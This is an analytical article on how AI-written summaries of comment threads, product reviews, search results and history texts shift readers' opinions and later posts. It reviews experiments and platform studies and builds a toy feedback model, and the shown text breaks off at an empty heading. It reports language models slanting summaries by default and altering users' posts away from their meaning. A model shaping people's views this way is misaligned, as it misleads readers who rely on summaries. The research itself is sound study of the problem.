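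Alessa and colleagues also measured how often summaries favour the opening of a text. They divided each source into thirds and used a program to score how close the summary was in meaning to each third. They counted a summary as biased if its score for the first third was more than 0.05 above its score for the middle third, a threshold they chose as a rule of thumb. The measure does not include the final third. The original four models produced biased summaries 5.94 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 10.12 per cent in the published version, again because the two added models did worse.

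A model that gives extra weight to the opening of a text can skew the tone of its summary, even if it gives no extra weight to positive words. The summary will be too positive if a review begins with praise and ends with a complaint, as the tablet review does, and too negative if the order is reversed. Some emphasis on the opening is reasonable, though, because many people state their main point first.

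A reviewer objected that the paper never compared the models with human summarisers, so it could not show whether people would have done better. The team accepted this but replied that human summarisers are not a realistic alternative at the scale on which companies use models. That may be true for millions of product reviews, but a town with 40 comments could ask someone to read them.

### What a brighter summary does to readers

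The same reviewer complained that the team had never tested whether altered sentiment changes what people decide, so it added an experiment with 70 people. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, some participants read original reviews of products such as headsets and radios, while others read summaries in which a model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that people who read the summaries said they would buy the product 83.7 per cent of the time, compared with 52.3 per cent for those who read the originals. Those who read the summaries were also willing to pay 4.5 per cent more.

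The published abstract describes this as people being "32% more likely" to buy, but 32 is the difference in percentage points between the rounded figures, 84 and 52. In relative terms, readers of the summaries were about 60 per cent more likely to buy.

Chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large, but the reported test overstates the certainty. Its chi-squared value of 78 would require roughly 690 answers if the two groups were of similar size, or about ten per participant. The test treats these answers as independent, but answers from the same person tend to be similar. The team did use a model designed for repeated answers for the result on prices.

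It is harder to say what caused the difference. Summaries are shorter and tidier than reviews, and people might be more willing to buy after reading any summary, even an accurate one. The reported comparison is between altered summaries and original reviews, so it can't separate the effect of tone from the effect of format. It is also unclear what choice participants faced. According to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy*, they chose between two manufacturers of each product. If so, the 52 per cent rate for the original reviews is close to chance, and the experiment measures how often people choose a product with a more positive summary over its rival, rather than how often they would buy it.

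The experiment also can't measure how much summaries affect readers on average, because the team chose examples with extreme changes. Among the original four models, such changes occurred in about 4 per cent of review summaries. If those summaries increased purchases by 31 percentage points and all others had no effect, the average increase would be slightly more than one point. Summaries that tone down praise might cancel even that increase. The true average could be higher with the two added models, which altered more reviews, but it is probably far below 32 points.

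*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that isolates tone better. The researchers asked 278 people in the United States to consider buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. Participants first saw the product's description, then either a summary or a set of customer reviews, then the other. After each stage they rated the product and their likelihood of buying it on five-point scales. The researchers made positive and negative versions of each summary by changing the evaluations but keeping the structure. For example, a camera's autofocus was described as fast in one version and slow in the other. The two versions were therefore much the same in length and style.

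The summaries shifted opinions in the expected direction, and negative summaries had a larger effect than positive ones. A summary that turns a bad verdict into a good one therefore does more harm than the added encouragement alone would, because it also removes a warning that would have influenced readers more. In the street debate, toning down the remark about ambulances could affect opinions more than exaggerating the pleasures of a quiet street.

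Placement mattered even more. Summaries had more influence when people read them before the reviews, while reviews had about the same influence in either position. When the two conflicted, participants sided more with the reviews, which they also rated as more helpful. They often underestimated how much the summaries had affected them. An overly positive summary is therefore most likely to mislead people who read it first and never reach the comments, as busy people do. Like Alessa and colleagues, Wang and colleagues tested large changes of tone. Their negative summaries reversed nearly every claim in the positive ones, so we can't infer from their results what the small shifts typical of real summaries would do.

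### Did Weibo's summaries change later posts?

On Weibo, some hashtags had summaries and others didn't, which gave researchers a natural experiment outside the laboratory. The Weibo researchers compared 2,209 hashtags with summaries to 2,728 without, using nearly a million posts in total. They divided the posts under each hashtag into those written up to the day it last appeared on the trending list and those written afterwards. They then calculated a difference in differences:

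effect = (after − before, with a summary) − (after − before, without a summary)

The second bracket accounts for changes that would have happened anyway, such as people calming down as a story gets old. Average sentiment under hashtags without summaries rose by only 0.003. The researchers analysed positive and negative summaries separately because, if sentiment spreads from summaries to readers, the effect should be above zero for positive summaries and below zero for negative ones. The confidence intervals below are calculated from the reported standard errors.

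| Tone of the summary | Estimated effect | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | -0.041 | 0.041 | -0.121 to 0.039 |
| Negative | 0.013 | 0.059 | -0.103 to 0.129 |

Neither effect differs significantly from zero, and both estimates are in the opposite direction from what spreading sentiment would produce. The results barely changed when the researchers matched hashtags on length, type, popularity and time on the trending list, or when they excluded hashtags that had trended more than once. The interval for positive summaries is narrow enough to make an average rise of more than about 0.04 unlikely. A rise of that size would be small compared with the 0.65 by which summaries exceeded the posts overall.

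This average includes everyone who posted, whether or not they had seen the summary. At the time, users of Weibo's mobile app had to tap a hashtag, scroll down to a folded summary and tap again to read it on a new page. The researchers do not know how many people did so. If 5 per cent of those who later posted had read a positive summary, and reading it raised the sentiment of their posts by 0.5, a very large effect, the average across all later posts would rise by only 0.025, well within the interval. The result is therefore weak evidence about how a summary affects the people who read it, although it is good evidence that folded summaries did not greatly change the overall sentiment on Weibo.

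The way the researchers grouped the hashtags could also hide a small effect. They sorted them by the tone of the summary, which depends partly on the tone of earlier posts. A hashtag whose early posts happen to be unusually cheerful is more likely to get a positive summary, and its later posts will tend to be more ordinary even if nobody reads the summary. This pushes the estimate down for positive summaries and up for negative ones, the same directions as the estimates in the table. Matching hashtags on their earlier sentiment would help, but the researchers matched only on other variables.

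Sentiment is also only a rough guide to opinion. After reading a summary, someone could switch from opposing a policy to supporting it and still write about it just as angrily. The summary could also affect the many readers who never post, or change what people write about without changing their tone, as some studies of shopping sites suggest. By May 2025, Weibo had given summaries their own tab on its website, so more people may now read them. Weibo could measure their effect by showing the summary to a random half of users and asking both halves what they think about the issue.

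## How saying or implying which side is ahead moves readers

The tone of a summary gives readers only a vague idea of which side is winning. A tally, meaning a count or percentage of the comments or people on each side, makes this explicit and looks more objective than any adjective. But the summariser has to choose what to count, and in the street debate the result depends heavily on that choice.

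### Four percentages from one thread

| What the summariser counts | In favour | Total | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comments | 24 | 40 | 60% |
| Comments that take a side | 24 | 34 | 71% |
| People who take a side | 18 | 28 | 64% |
| All people | 18 | 34 | 53% |

All four figures are correct (the two totals of 34 are a coincidence). A campaigner for the closure would quote 71 per cent and an opponent 53 per cent, and each could defend the choice. If its instructions don't specify what to count, a language model will also pick one of these figures, even if it favours neither side, and it may pick another on the next run.

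None of them is a forecast of the vote. The ballot will presumably offer only yes and no, so the six people with mixed views will have to choose, and support for the closure among the commenters could end up anywhere from 53 to 71 per cent. Most of the town never commented. Even if the 34 commenters were a random sample of voters, which they are not, the margin of error on 53 per cent would be about 17 points in either direction.

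Readers can also misinterpret a correct figure. They may take "53 per cent in favour" to mean that 47 per cent are against, when only 29 per cent of the commenters oppose the closure.

Before it counts anything, the model also has to decide which side each comment takes, and it will get some of them wrong. Suppose it labels a share a of the comments correctly and divides its errors evenly between the two wrong labels. The number of comments it labels as supportive will then be, on average:

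24a + 16(1 − a)/2 = 8 + 16a

If the model is right 80 per cent of the time, it will count about 21 supportive comments instead of 24, so the tally drops from 60 to 52 per cent. The number of opposing comments rises slightly, from 10 to 11. Random errors pull every tally towards an even split, and the distortion is greatest when the discussion is most lopsided. If 90 out of 100 comments were supportive, the same model would report about 73. A summariser with no slant can therefore produce a mild false balance through random errors alone.

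Real errors are unlikely to be random. "Fine, but only at weekends" looks a lot like support. If the model labels all six mixed comments that way, the tally becomes 30 out of 40, or 75 per cent; if it counts them as opposition, the tally is 24 to 16. Misreading sarcasm is worse, because it moves a comment from one side to the other. If the one person who thought of the ambulances had written "great idea, they can just fly over the planters", a model that took this literally might count the strongest objection in the thread as a vote in favour and report 25 to 9.

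### Percentages and narratives in one experiment

A summary can also describe both sides in prose and leave readers to infer the balance. *Narratives and Perspectives* (Govers, Sew and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats in an experiment in which 144 participants read simulated online discussions. One AI tool displayed the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed. The other wrote a short narrative summary of what people in the thread were saying.

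*Narratives and Perspectives*, a review of the paper from CHI 2026 map, describes the study's set-up. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 generated six Reddit-style threads, with civil or toxic exchanges between users with strong opinions for or against the topic. The participants were from the United States and had a fixed time to read. They saw the summaries before the comments, which is where platforms tend to put them.

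The percentages made readers conform to the majority view more than reading the comments alone did. The narrative summaries instead made polarised threads look more balanced than they were, and readers changed their opinions less.

The comparison with reading the comments alone is important because anyone who reads a lopsided thread can already see which side most people are on. The percentages must have had some further effect. Perhaps readers underestimate majorities when they skim, and seeing the percentages corrects their estimate. Or they may have judged the majority correctly but given it more weight once they saw it as a figure. A display that corrects a mistaken impression is easier to defend than one that only adds pressure. Researchers could test which explanation is right by asking participants to estimate the split before they see the percentages, then checking whether those who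 guessed correctly also changed their views.

If percentages do push readers, the choice between 53 and 71 per cent matters. As a rough model, suppose that a reader's opinion moves in proportion to the majority they perceive:

shift = c(2p − 1)

Here p is the share of people the reader believes to be in favour, and c is how far the reader would move if everybody agreed. If readers assume that everyone who isn't in favour is against, a tally of 71 per cent moves them by 0.41c and a tally of 53 per cent by 0.06c. The same thread would therefore move readers about seven times as far under one honest method of counting as under another. The factor of seven is only illustrative, since conformity may not increase linearly with p.

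The narrative result is less intuitive, but a plausible explanation is that prose can make the sides seem balanced. "Supporters expect less noise, while opponents worry about parking" gives each side one clause, and would be equally accurate if the sides stood at 18 to 10, 27 to 1 or 14 to 14. Words such as "most" and "some" give only a rough idea of the split, because "most residents" can mean anything from 51 to 99 per cent. Developers also tend to want models to be even-handed about politics, which may encourage models to give each side one clause even when the discussion was lopsided.

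It is not entirely clear what readers got wrong. People in a polarised thread hold strong, opposed opinions, but the two sides can be equal or unequal in number. Readers of a calm narrative might think that the sides are closer in number than they are, or that they are closer in opinion. In the street debate, the first mistake would lead someone to expect a close vote, and the second would lead them to expect that a compromise about weekends will satisfy everybody.

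Neither tool significantly changed participants' willingness to join in, though the tone of the thread did. Heseltine and colleagues, by contrast, found that summaries reduced engagement in interactive simulations. The null result is not strong evidence that the tools had no effect. An experiment that divided 144 people into two equal groups and asked each person one question would reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. Govers and colleagues used statistical models that can handle several answers per person, which helps, but they could still have missed a modest drop in willingness.

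The experiment gives fairly good evidence that the format of a summary affects opinions, since the researchers controlled the discussions that people read. It is weaker evidence of how strong the effect would be in a real town. The simulated commenters were strangers with fixed, forceful views, so none of them resembled the six residents who would accept a closure at weekends, and there was no obvious difficulty in deciding whom to count in the total. Residents who recognise the names in the thread might also conform more than the participants did.

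### Is it bad if readers change their minds less?

A summary that leaves opinions unchanged may reassure people who worry about steering, but it can also keep readers from finding out that they are wrong, which is part of why people read discussions. Whether it does depends on what would have changed their minds if they had read the thread without the summary.

Sometimes the size of the majority is itself evidence. Suppose the question has a correct answer, such as whether the closure would delay ambulances, and each person has a 60 per cent chance of being right, independently of everyone else. If 18 people say one thing and 10 say the other, the odds that the majority is right are:

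(0.6/0.4)^(18 − 10) ≈ 26 to 1

A summary that makes 18 to 10 look like an even split discards this evidence, while one that counts comments rather than people exaggerates it. A count of 24 to 10 would imply odds of about 290 to 1, because it treats each repeat comment by the two enthusiasts as a new check of the facts.

In practice the majority is much weaker evidence than 26 to 1. People in a thread read each other's comments before writing their own, so their errors are not independent, like those of the later guesses in the experiment by Lorenz and colleagues. Many questions in the street debate are also matters of preference with no correct answer, such as whether quiet evenings are worth a longer walk from the car. On these questions, a resident can learn from the majority only what the neighbours want. A considerate voter might take that into account, but it is no reason for them to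 change their own preference.

If readers of the narrative summaries changed their minds less because they no longer felt outnumbered, the summaries probably protected them from majority pressure in many cases. But if they did so because the prose made every argument sound equally reasonable, the summaries made it harder for them to recognize the stronger arguments. The finding that readers misjudged the balance fits the first explanation better, but both could be true. One could test this by adding a decisive argument to the weaker side of a thread and seeing whether readers of the narrative summary still respond to it.

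Even when false balance protects readers from conformity, it does so by giving them a false belief that they may act on. An opponent who thinks the town is evenly split may refuse the best compromise available. A platform could shield people from the majority's influence without misleading them by withholding the tally until they have voted.

Less opinion change also favours the side people already supported. If most residents start out in favour and the ambulance objection is correct, a summary that keeps opinions where they are helps the wrong side.

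*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that news summaries from web browsers with built-in AI are clearer than the original articles and have a weaker partisan stance, less ideological intensity and less negative emotion. The study also notes that emotional and evaluative language can convey how urgent or important something is, and that some people think it makes a journalist's own bias easier to see. It measured changes in the text and left the effects on readers to future experiments. Calmer summaries could make readers less hostile or less alert.

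### One-sided summaries of balanced search results

A summary can favour one side without giving or implying a count. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,004 US adults. Each participant saw a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had twelve results in random order: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral.

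For 396 participants, the page contained only these results. The others also saw a 100-word summary at the top or in the middle. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote it from the same results, with instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. The summaries therefore added no information. They repeated one side of an evenly balanced set of results and left out the other, much as Summary A leaves out the ambulances. Participants spent about as long reading the page with a summary as without one, so extra reading time is unlikely to explain the results.

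Participants then answered questions on six-point scales about their attitude to the product or practice, their own intentions and a related policy. The table shows the difference from people who saw no summary, and positive numbers mean more favourable views. The figures in brackets are Cohen's d, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation of individual answers, which allows comparison between studies that use different scales.

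| Outcome | Benefits summary | Harms summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | +0.38 (0.25) | −0.40 (−0.27) |
| Intention | +0.15 (0.09), not significant | −0.35 (−0.21) |
| Policy support | +0.06 (0.04), not significant | −0.34 (−0.23) |

An effect of 0.25 standard deviations is modest, but it took only 100 words to produce and would move someone from the median opinion to about the 60th percentile. Two groups that read opposite summaries of the same page would differ in attitude by 0.77 points, or about half a standard deviation.

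Xu and colleagues conclude that summaries also influence intentions and policy support. Their tests for this combine the two kinds of summary, but taken separately, only the summaries about harms had a significant effect on either outcome. When Xu and colleagues compared the strength of the two effects directly, the differences were not significant, although the result for policy support was fairly close (p = 0.097). The data therefore don't quite support the conclusion that warnings are more powerful than reassurance, which Wang and colleagues found with product summaries.

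The summary's position on the page changed its effect on attitudes but made no significant difference to the other outcomes. A harms summary shifted attitudes by 0.26 points more at the top of the page than in the middle. Since the groups were nearly equal in size, the effect must have been about −0.53 at the top and about half that, −0.27, in the middle. For benefits summaries, the difference was smaller and not significant on its own.

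Wang and colleagues found a larger difference. On their five-point scale, a summary moved attitudes in its own direction by about 0.89 points when people read it before the reviews and by 0.39 when they read it afterwards. Part of that gap may arise because readers who have already moved in one direction have less room to move further. Still, in both experiments a summary had a larger effect when people saw it first, which anchoring would explain.

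Benefits summaries had more influence on people who said they knew little about the topic, but familiarity made no significant difference to how harms summaries affected attitudes. People who trusted AI in general were also easier to persuade by several measures. But participants rated their familiarity and trust after seeing the page, so the summary may have affected those ratings too. For example, reading a confident paragraph about raw milk might make someone feel more familiar with it.

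The experiment had no balanced summary, so it can't show what effect one would have had. But the opposing summaries moved attitudes in opposite directions, which the mere presence of an AI summary could not do. Participants seem not to have held the slant against either version. They trusted the two about equally and found the one about harms somewhat more useful. They could have noticed that the summary left out one side, because the same page displayed four results for each side of the question.

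### Slant by default and slant on request

Xu and colleagues told the model which side to emphasise. A town clerk who asks for a summary of the street debate would normally give no such instruction, so it matters whether models slant a text without being told to. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested both instructed and uninstructed slant with 1,912 participants, sampled to resemble the US population on several characteristics.

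Participants read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and a series of student protests in 1968 that led to Ethnic Studies departments. Some participants read summaries from Wikipedia, while others read one of three versions by GPT-4o. For the default version, the researchers told the model only to act as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they used survey data to give it political opinions. All the versions were factually accurate but differed in framing, tone and emphasis.

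After each summary, participants gave their views on related questions, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The scale ran from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Mean opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
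| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

The default summaries moved opinions in a liberal direction, about half as far as the deliberately liberal summaries did. The conservative summaries moved opinions in the opposite direction by about as much as the default ones. All three differences were statistically significant. In supplementary tests, GPT-4o tended to frame other events in a liberal way, including protests against unions, even without the instruction to act as a historian. It seemed to use a conservative framing only when explicitly asked.

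The default effect is the most relevant to ordinary use and also the least certain. If the four groups were of similar size, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.01 to 0.27, so the effect could be anything from negligible to as large as that of a deliberately liberal text. The comparison with Wikipedia shows that the two texts influence readers differently, but not which is closer to neutral. Someone who thinks Wikipedia presents the strikers too unfavourably could describe the same result as a conservative slant in Wikipedia. GPT-4o is an old model, and current models may not share its leanings.

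The liberal summaries moved readers by about the same amount on the five-point scale whatever their politics: 0.21 for liberals, 0.18 for moderates and 0.19 for conservatives. The conservative summaries moved conservatives by 0.17 in the conservative direction but had no significant effect on moderates or liberals. Shu and colleagues suggest that the model may have written a less persuasive text because the conservative instruction conflicted with its own leanings. Another possible reason is that both events were left-wing protests, and readers may find it easier to sympathise with people in a story than to turn against them.

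The default summaries had no significant effect within any of the three political groups. This mostly reflects the smaller samples rather than a conflict with the overall result. With a third of the readers, an effect would have to reach about 0.22 standard deviations to be significant, so a uniform effect of 0.14 would usually go undetected in each group. However, a further analysis moderately favoured no effect within the groups, so a replication would be useful.

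The researchers deliberately chose obscure topics. In *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026), Karell, one of the researchers, says that well-known events such as the September 11 attacks would probably have produced no effect, because people already have firm opinions about them. Karell had half expected to find no effect even with obscure events, and describes the effects as modest.

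Slant can also appear when a model edits what people write. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* examined models that improve users' posts or add context to them. According to the University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026), posts on divisive subjects came out leaning a different way after the models had edited them, although the instructions were to keep what the writer meant. Such instructions may therefore not be enough to remove slant. The researchers also argue that small shifts could accumulate as posts spread through a network, though experiments on individual readers cannot support a claim that broad.

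### From search pages and history to a street debate

Neither Xu and colleagues nor Shu and colleagues tested summaries of a debate. Their readers saw search results or historical accounts, which have no commenters, so there was no majority to join. The effects must come from which points a text includes and how it presents them, and a discussion summary can influence readers in the same way. Summary A would still favour the closure without "24 to 10" in its first line, because it gives two benefits that supporters expect and one worry from opponents, about parking.

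Readers of a slanted discussion summary can also get a wrong impression of how many people hold each view. Unlike a reader who learns only about the benefits of raw milk, a reader who learns only about the benefits of closing the street may also conclude that hardly anyone objects. Conformity could then add to the effect of the slant, which would make the figures from search pages too low for discussions. A narrative that gives each side one clause might instead weaken the majority's influence, as in the experiment by Govers and colleagues. The combined effect is hard to guess, and adding up the effect sizes from separate experiments would not give it.

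There are also reasons to expect smaller effects in a real discussion. Xu and colleagues asked for completely one-sided summaries, while a clerk would ask for a fair one, so the 0.14 from the default history summaries is probably a better starting point than 0.25. Participants in their experiment could not click on any of the results, but residents can open the thread, and those who do will probably give the comments more weight. When summaries and reviews conflicted in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, 46 per cent of the summaries left people's attitudes unchanged, compared with 23 per cent of the sets of reviews, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

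Familiarity should matter too, but the evidence is mixed. Karell's remark about famous events and the results for benefits summaries in the search experiment support the expectation that people who live on the street will be harder to sway. But the harms summaries influenced the attitudes of well-informed and poorly informed people to a similar degree, so a summary that dwells on the dangers of a closure might sway even residents who know the street well.

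The experiments also differ from the town's vote in timing. Participants in both gave their opinions within minutes of reading, but the town votes after a week. By then, people may have forgotten the summary or talked to neighbours who have read something else. They may also have read several more summaries with the same slant.

Small shifts in opinion can change the result of a close vote. Suppose that residents' enthusiasm for the closure follows a bell curve and that everyone above a certain point votes yes. If 53 per cent would have voted yes, a shift of 0.14 standard deviations against the closure would reduce that to about 47 per cent and defeat it. This assumes that every voter reads the summary and that the effect lasts until the vote. If only a quarter of voters read it, support would fall to about 52 per cent and the closure would pass. If 60 per cent would have voted yes, the closure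 would pass with about 55 per cent even if every voter read the summary.

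## How summaries change what people write next

People who read those search pages and history texts answered a few questions, and the experiment ended there. In an open discussion, a reader can also post a comment, which the summariser may draw on when it next updates the summary. A slant in the first summary can therefore enter the discussion itself, and from then on even a faithful summary will reproduce it.

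Some platforms repeat this loop often. Dataconomy reported that Apple planned to refresh its App Store summaries at least once a week as new reviews came in. Quan and Shen outline the first half of the loop for online shopping, where customers who used to read each other's reviews now read a model's summary of them. Customers complete the loop if they then write reviews of their own.

Suppose the town posts a summary of the first 40 comments on the street closure, with room for five of the six points. Another 40 comments follow. Suppose 30 per cent of these respond to the summary, spread evenly over its five points, and the rest are what people would have written anyway, with one in 40 of the rest mentioning ambulances. If the summary leaves ambulances out, 1.75 per cent of the new comments will mention them, or fewer than one comment on average. If it includes them, 7.75 per cent will, or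 about three comments.

A summariser that favours common points would then probably keep ambulances in one town's second summary and drop them again from the other's. One sentence could therefore lead the two towns to have different debates, even though they started with the same 40 comments.

This can happen without anyone changing sides. If a summary mentions a worry about parking, a supporter may reply that there is plenty behind the church. The reply rejects the worry but still makes parking a larger part of the thread.

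### Better comments, less engagement

Heseltine and colleagues studied this step in two preregistered experiments that tested how AI-generated summaries affected participants in simulated social media conversations. The summaries improved the quality of people's comments without systematically making them more toxic or more negative. But people engaged less with the threads, and their comments were closer in meaning to the summary. The researchers conclude that summaries act as "informational anchors".

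Comments written after reading a summary may seem better partly because they resemble it. A summary sets out arguments clearly, so a comment that borrows from it will probably look better reasoned, even if it adds nothing to the discussion. A town would learn more from twenty clumsy comments that raise both parking and ambulances than from twenty well-written ones that raise only parking. Scoring each comment on what it adds to earlier ones, as well as on its quality, would help to separate improvement in quality from similarity to the summary.

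A comment can also be close in meaning to a summary without agreeing with it. The supporter who mentions the parking behind the church has written something close to the summary while arguing against part of it. So the experiments are good evidence that summaries influence what people write about, but weaker evidence that they influence which side people take.

Lower engagement could mean that people learned what they wanted to know from the summary and left, which saved them time. But the next summary depends greatly on who leaves. Suppose 100 people would have commented, 60 for the closure and 40 against, but 25 of them decide not to. If all 25 supported the closure, the remaining comments would be 40 to 35 against it.

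| Who stays silent | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 supporters and 10 opponents | 45 | 30 | 60% |
| 25 supporters | 35 | 40 | 47% |
| 25 opponents | 60 | 15 | 80% |

Depending on who leaves, the same fall in engagement can preserve the balance of views expressed, reverse it, or turn a small majority into a large one, even if nobody changes their mind. Supporters might leave because the summary already includes their point, and opponents because it makes them feel outnumbered. Simulated conversations may not show which effect is stronger in a real town, where people have to live with the decision and with each other.

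### TripAdvisor's hotel summaries

Review sites offer evidence from outside experiments. In November 2023, TripAdvisor began showing model-written summaries of recent reviews at the top of some hotels' review pages. *The Effect of Review Summary*, by Cheng, Gao and colleagues, compared reviews of 619 of these hotels in Texas, California and New York with reviews of the same hotels on Expedia, which had no summaries. The comparison covered the three months before and after the launch. It accounts for changes to the hotels themselves, such as renovated rooms, because these should affect reviews on both sites.

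| Outcome on TripAdvisor, relative to Expedia | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reviews per month | −18.0% | −21.9% to −13.8% |
| Average rating, in stars | +0.056 | +0.007 to +0.105 |
| Average length of reviews | −3.9% | −7.8% to +0.1% |

The intervals follow from the reported standard errors. The drop in the number of reviews is large and clear. The rise in ratings is small, and the fall in length could be due to chance.

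The comparison would be misleading if TripAdvisor had changed something else that November. But the number of reviews fell by about 22 per cent where the summary drew on many reviews and by 13 per cent where it drew on few. It also fell more where the summary was easier to read. This pattern fits the idea that people stop writing when a good summary has already covered their point, but it isn't conclusive, because any change on the site might affect reviews of busy hotels differently.

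Much of the increase in ratings may come from unhappy guests who stopped writing reviews. The share of strongly negative reviews fell by 1.2 percentage points. If those reviews gave one star and the others averaged four, losing them would raise the average rating by about 0.012 × 3 = 0.036 stars, or roughly two thirds of the total increase. The rest could come from guests who gave slightly higher ratings after reading a positive summary. Some unhappy guests may also have written milder reviews instead of none.

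Strongly negative reviews declined mostly at cheaper hotels. Their share fell by 2.1 percentage points at hotels with fewer than four stars and by a statistically insignificant 0.4 points at the rest. Criticism may therefore have become scarcer at the hotels where travellers most needed it.

*"Word-of-AI" and Matching Quality* (2025), by the same team, offers a more positive explanation. Summaries may reduce uncertainty and help people choose hotels that suit them, so that fewer have a bad stay. Unsatisfactory stays declined because guests had better experiences with rooms, value, noise and service. Timing could help distinguish the explanations. Many guests who wrote reviews in the first weeks after the launch must have booked before it, so better matching should raise ratings gradually, while imitation and silence can affect them immediately.

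A summary can match travellers with hotels that suit them better, for example by helping them avoid a noisy one. The street debate has no obvious equivalent, because the residents will all get the same street. If complaints about the closure become rarer after a summary appears, the town shouldn't assume that people have become happier with the plan.

Cheng and colleagues also found that later reviews resembled the summaries more closely in topic, sentiment, length and readability. Topic similarity rose by only 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, but even a change that small can be statistically significant in a sample of more than 89,000 reviews. The researchers attribute the imitation mainly to inexperienced reviewers. The estimates were 0.006 for them and 0.005 for experienced reviewers. Only the first was statistically significant, but the difference between the two groups is negligible.

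The reviews also became less concrete, which could matter more in a public debate. "Access could be a problem" is much easier to ignore than "the ambulance for number 14 comes down this street twice a month".

### Why the review sites disagree

Studies of other platforms have had different results. *AI in the Pen* (Wang, Liang and Wei, 2025) reports that Su et al. (2024) found that the number of reviews rose after a site introduced summaries, and that Kim et al. (2024) found more comments and more commenters. Koo et al. (2025), however, agree with the TripAdvisor study that later reviews become more like the summaries.

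Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Summaries and Online Review Contributions*, found that reviewers tended to depart from AI summaries rather than imitate them. They studied two leading Chinese travel sites, where some summaries covered only review text and others also covered photographs. After text-only summaries appeared, a larger share of reviews included images, and the reviews without images became more novel in meaning. When summaries covered images too, people moved towards text-only reviews, while the images that others posted became more novel. The researchers suggest that reviewers want to be unique and so try to differ from the summary.

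Some of this novelty could arise without anyone trying to be different. If people who would only have repeated the summary stop writing, the remaining reviews will be more novel on average. Following the same reviewers before and after a summary appears would help distinguish the two explanations. Either would be good news for a town, because losing repeated points matters less than losing new ones.

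It is harder to explain why summaries lead to fewer contributions on some sites and more on others. A hotel review records one person's stay, and a summary may already include everything that person meant to report. A comment in a conversation is often a reply, so a summary might give a newcomer something to reply to. But Heseltine and colleagues found less engagement in conversations, which counts against this explanation. Perhaps the effect depends on whether the summary makes readers feel there is nothing left to add.

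Some disagreements about variety may come from what researchers measure. Suppose six residents each write about a different one of the six points, so each comment covers one point and the thread covers all six. Now suppose a summary prompts all six residents to discuss noise, parking and deliveries. Each comment now covers three points, but so does the whole thread. Researchers would report more variety if they scored individual comments and less if they scored the thread.

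Yelp's writing prompts may have had a similar effect. Since April 2023, Yelp has shown restaurant reviewers the words "Food", "Service" and "Ambiance", and ticked off each one as they cover it. *AI in the Pen* examines 1.56 million reviews of 46,190 restaurants in seven American cities, comparing 2023 with 2022. With the prompts, reviews gave more space to service and ambiance and were 4.8 per cent longer, but there were 2.5 per cent fewer of them. They also received 3.7 per cent fewer "helpful" votes, which the researchers attribute to the reviews' greater complexity.

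Those prompts contained only three topics and no opinions. A summary that lists noise, parking and deliveries also works as a checklist, whatever its tone. A resident who has covered all three may feel finished before thinking of ambulances.

### A simple model of the loop

The experiments and review sites cover one or a few trips round the loop. A small model can illustrate what might happen over many. Let x(t) be the average opinion that people express in round t, from 0 (entirely against the closure) to 1 (entirely in favour). Let x₀ be the opinion they would express without a summary, b the slant the summary adds and w the weight that readers give it. Then:

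x(t+1) = (1 − w)x₀ + w(x(t) + b)

In each round, people mix their own opinion with the one the summary reports. To find where this ends up, suppose that opinion has settled at some value x*, so that x(t+1) = x(t) = x*:

x* = (1 − w)x₀ + w(x* + b)

(1 − w)x* = (1 − w)x₀ + wb

x* − x₀ = wb / (1 − w)

The first summary shifts opinion by wb. The second includes that shift and adds its own slant, so the total shift becomes wb + w²b, and so on with each later summary. The following figures assume a slant (b) of 0.1, which means that the summary of a thread with 53 per cent support would always report 63 per cent.

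| Weight on the summary (w) | Shift after one summary | Shift after five | Long-run shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 0.3 | 0.030 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.097 | 0.100 |
| 0.8 | 0.080 | 0.269 | 0.400 |

The loop increases the effect of the first summary by less than half when w = 0.3, but multiplies it by five when w = 0.8. How serious the feedback is therefore depends mostly on how much attention people give the summary, so a slant that is harmless in one setting can decide the outcome in another.

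We can roughly guess w from the search-page experiment by Xu and colleagues. People who read opposite summaries of the same results differed in attitude by 0.77 points on a six-point scale, or 0.15 of the scale's length. That puts w at about 0.15 if the two summaries were at opposite ends of the scale, or about 0.3 if they were only half the scale apart. At these values, the first one or two summaries produce most of the long-run shift. The Weibo researchers detected no change in the sentiment of later posts, which is also compatible with a small w, though few users may have opened the summaries.

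People could also give a summary negative weight. Zhou and colleagues suggest that reviewers try to differ from the summary. If reviewers do this in their opinions as well as their subject matter, w might be −0.3. The long-run shift would then be −0.023, so the discussion would lean slightly away from the summary's slant. This is only a possibility, because the study measured novelty rather than opinion.

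The model fails near the ends of the scale, because a summariser cannot keep adding the same slant to a discussion that is already almost unanimous. For example, if x₀ is 0.7, b is 0.1 and w is 0.8, the model predicts that opinion will settle at 1.1, which is impossible.

### When a model rewrites every post

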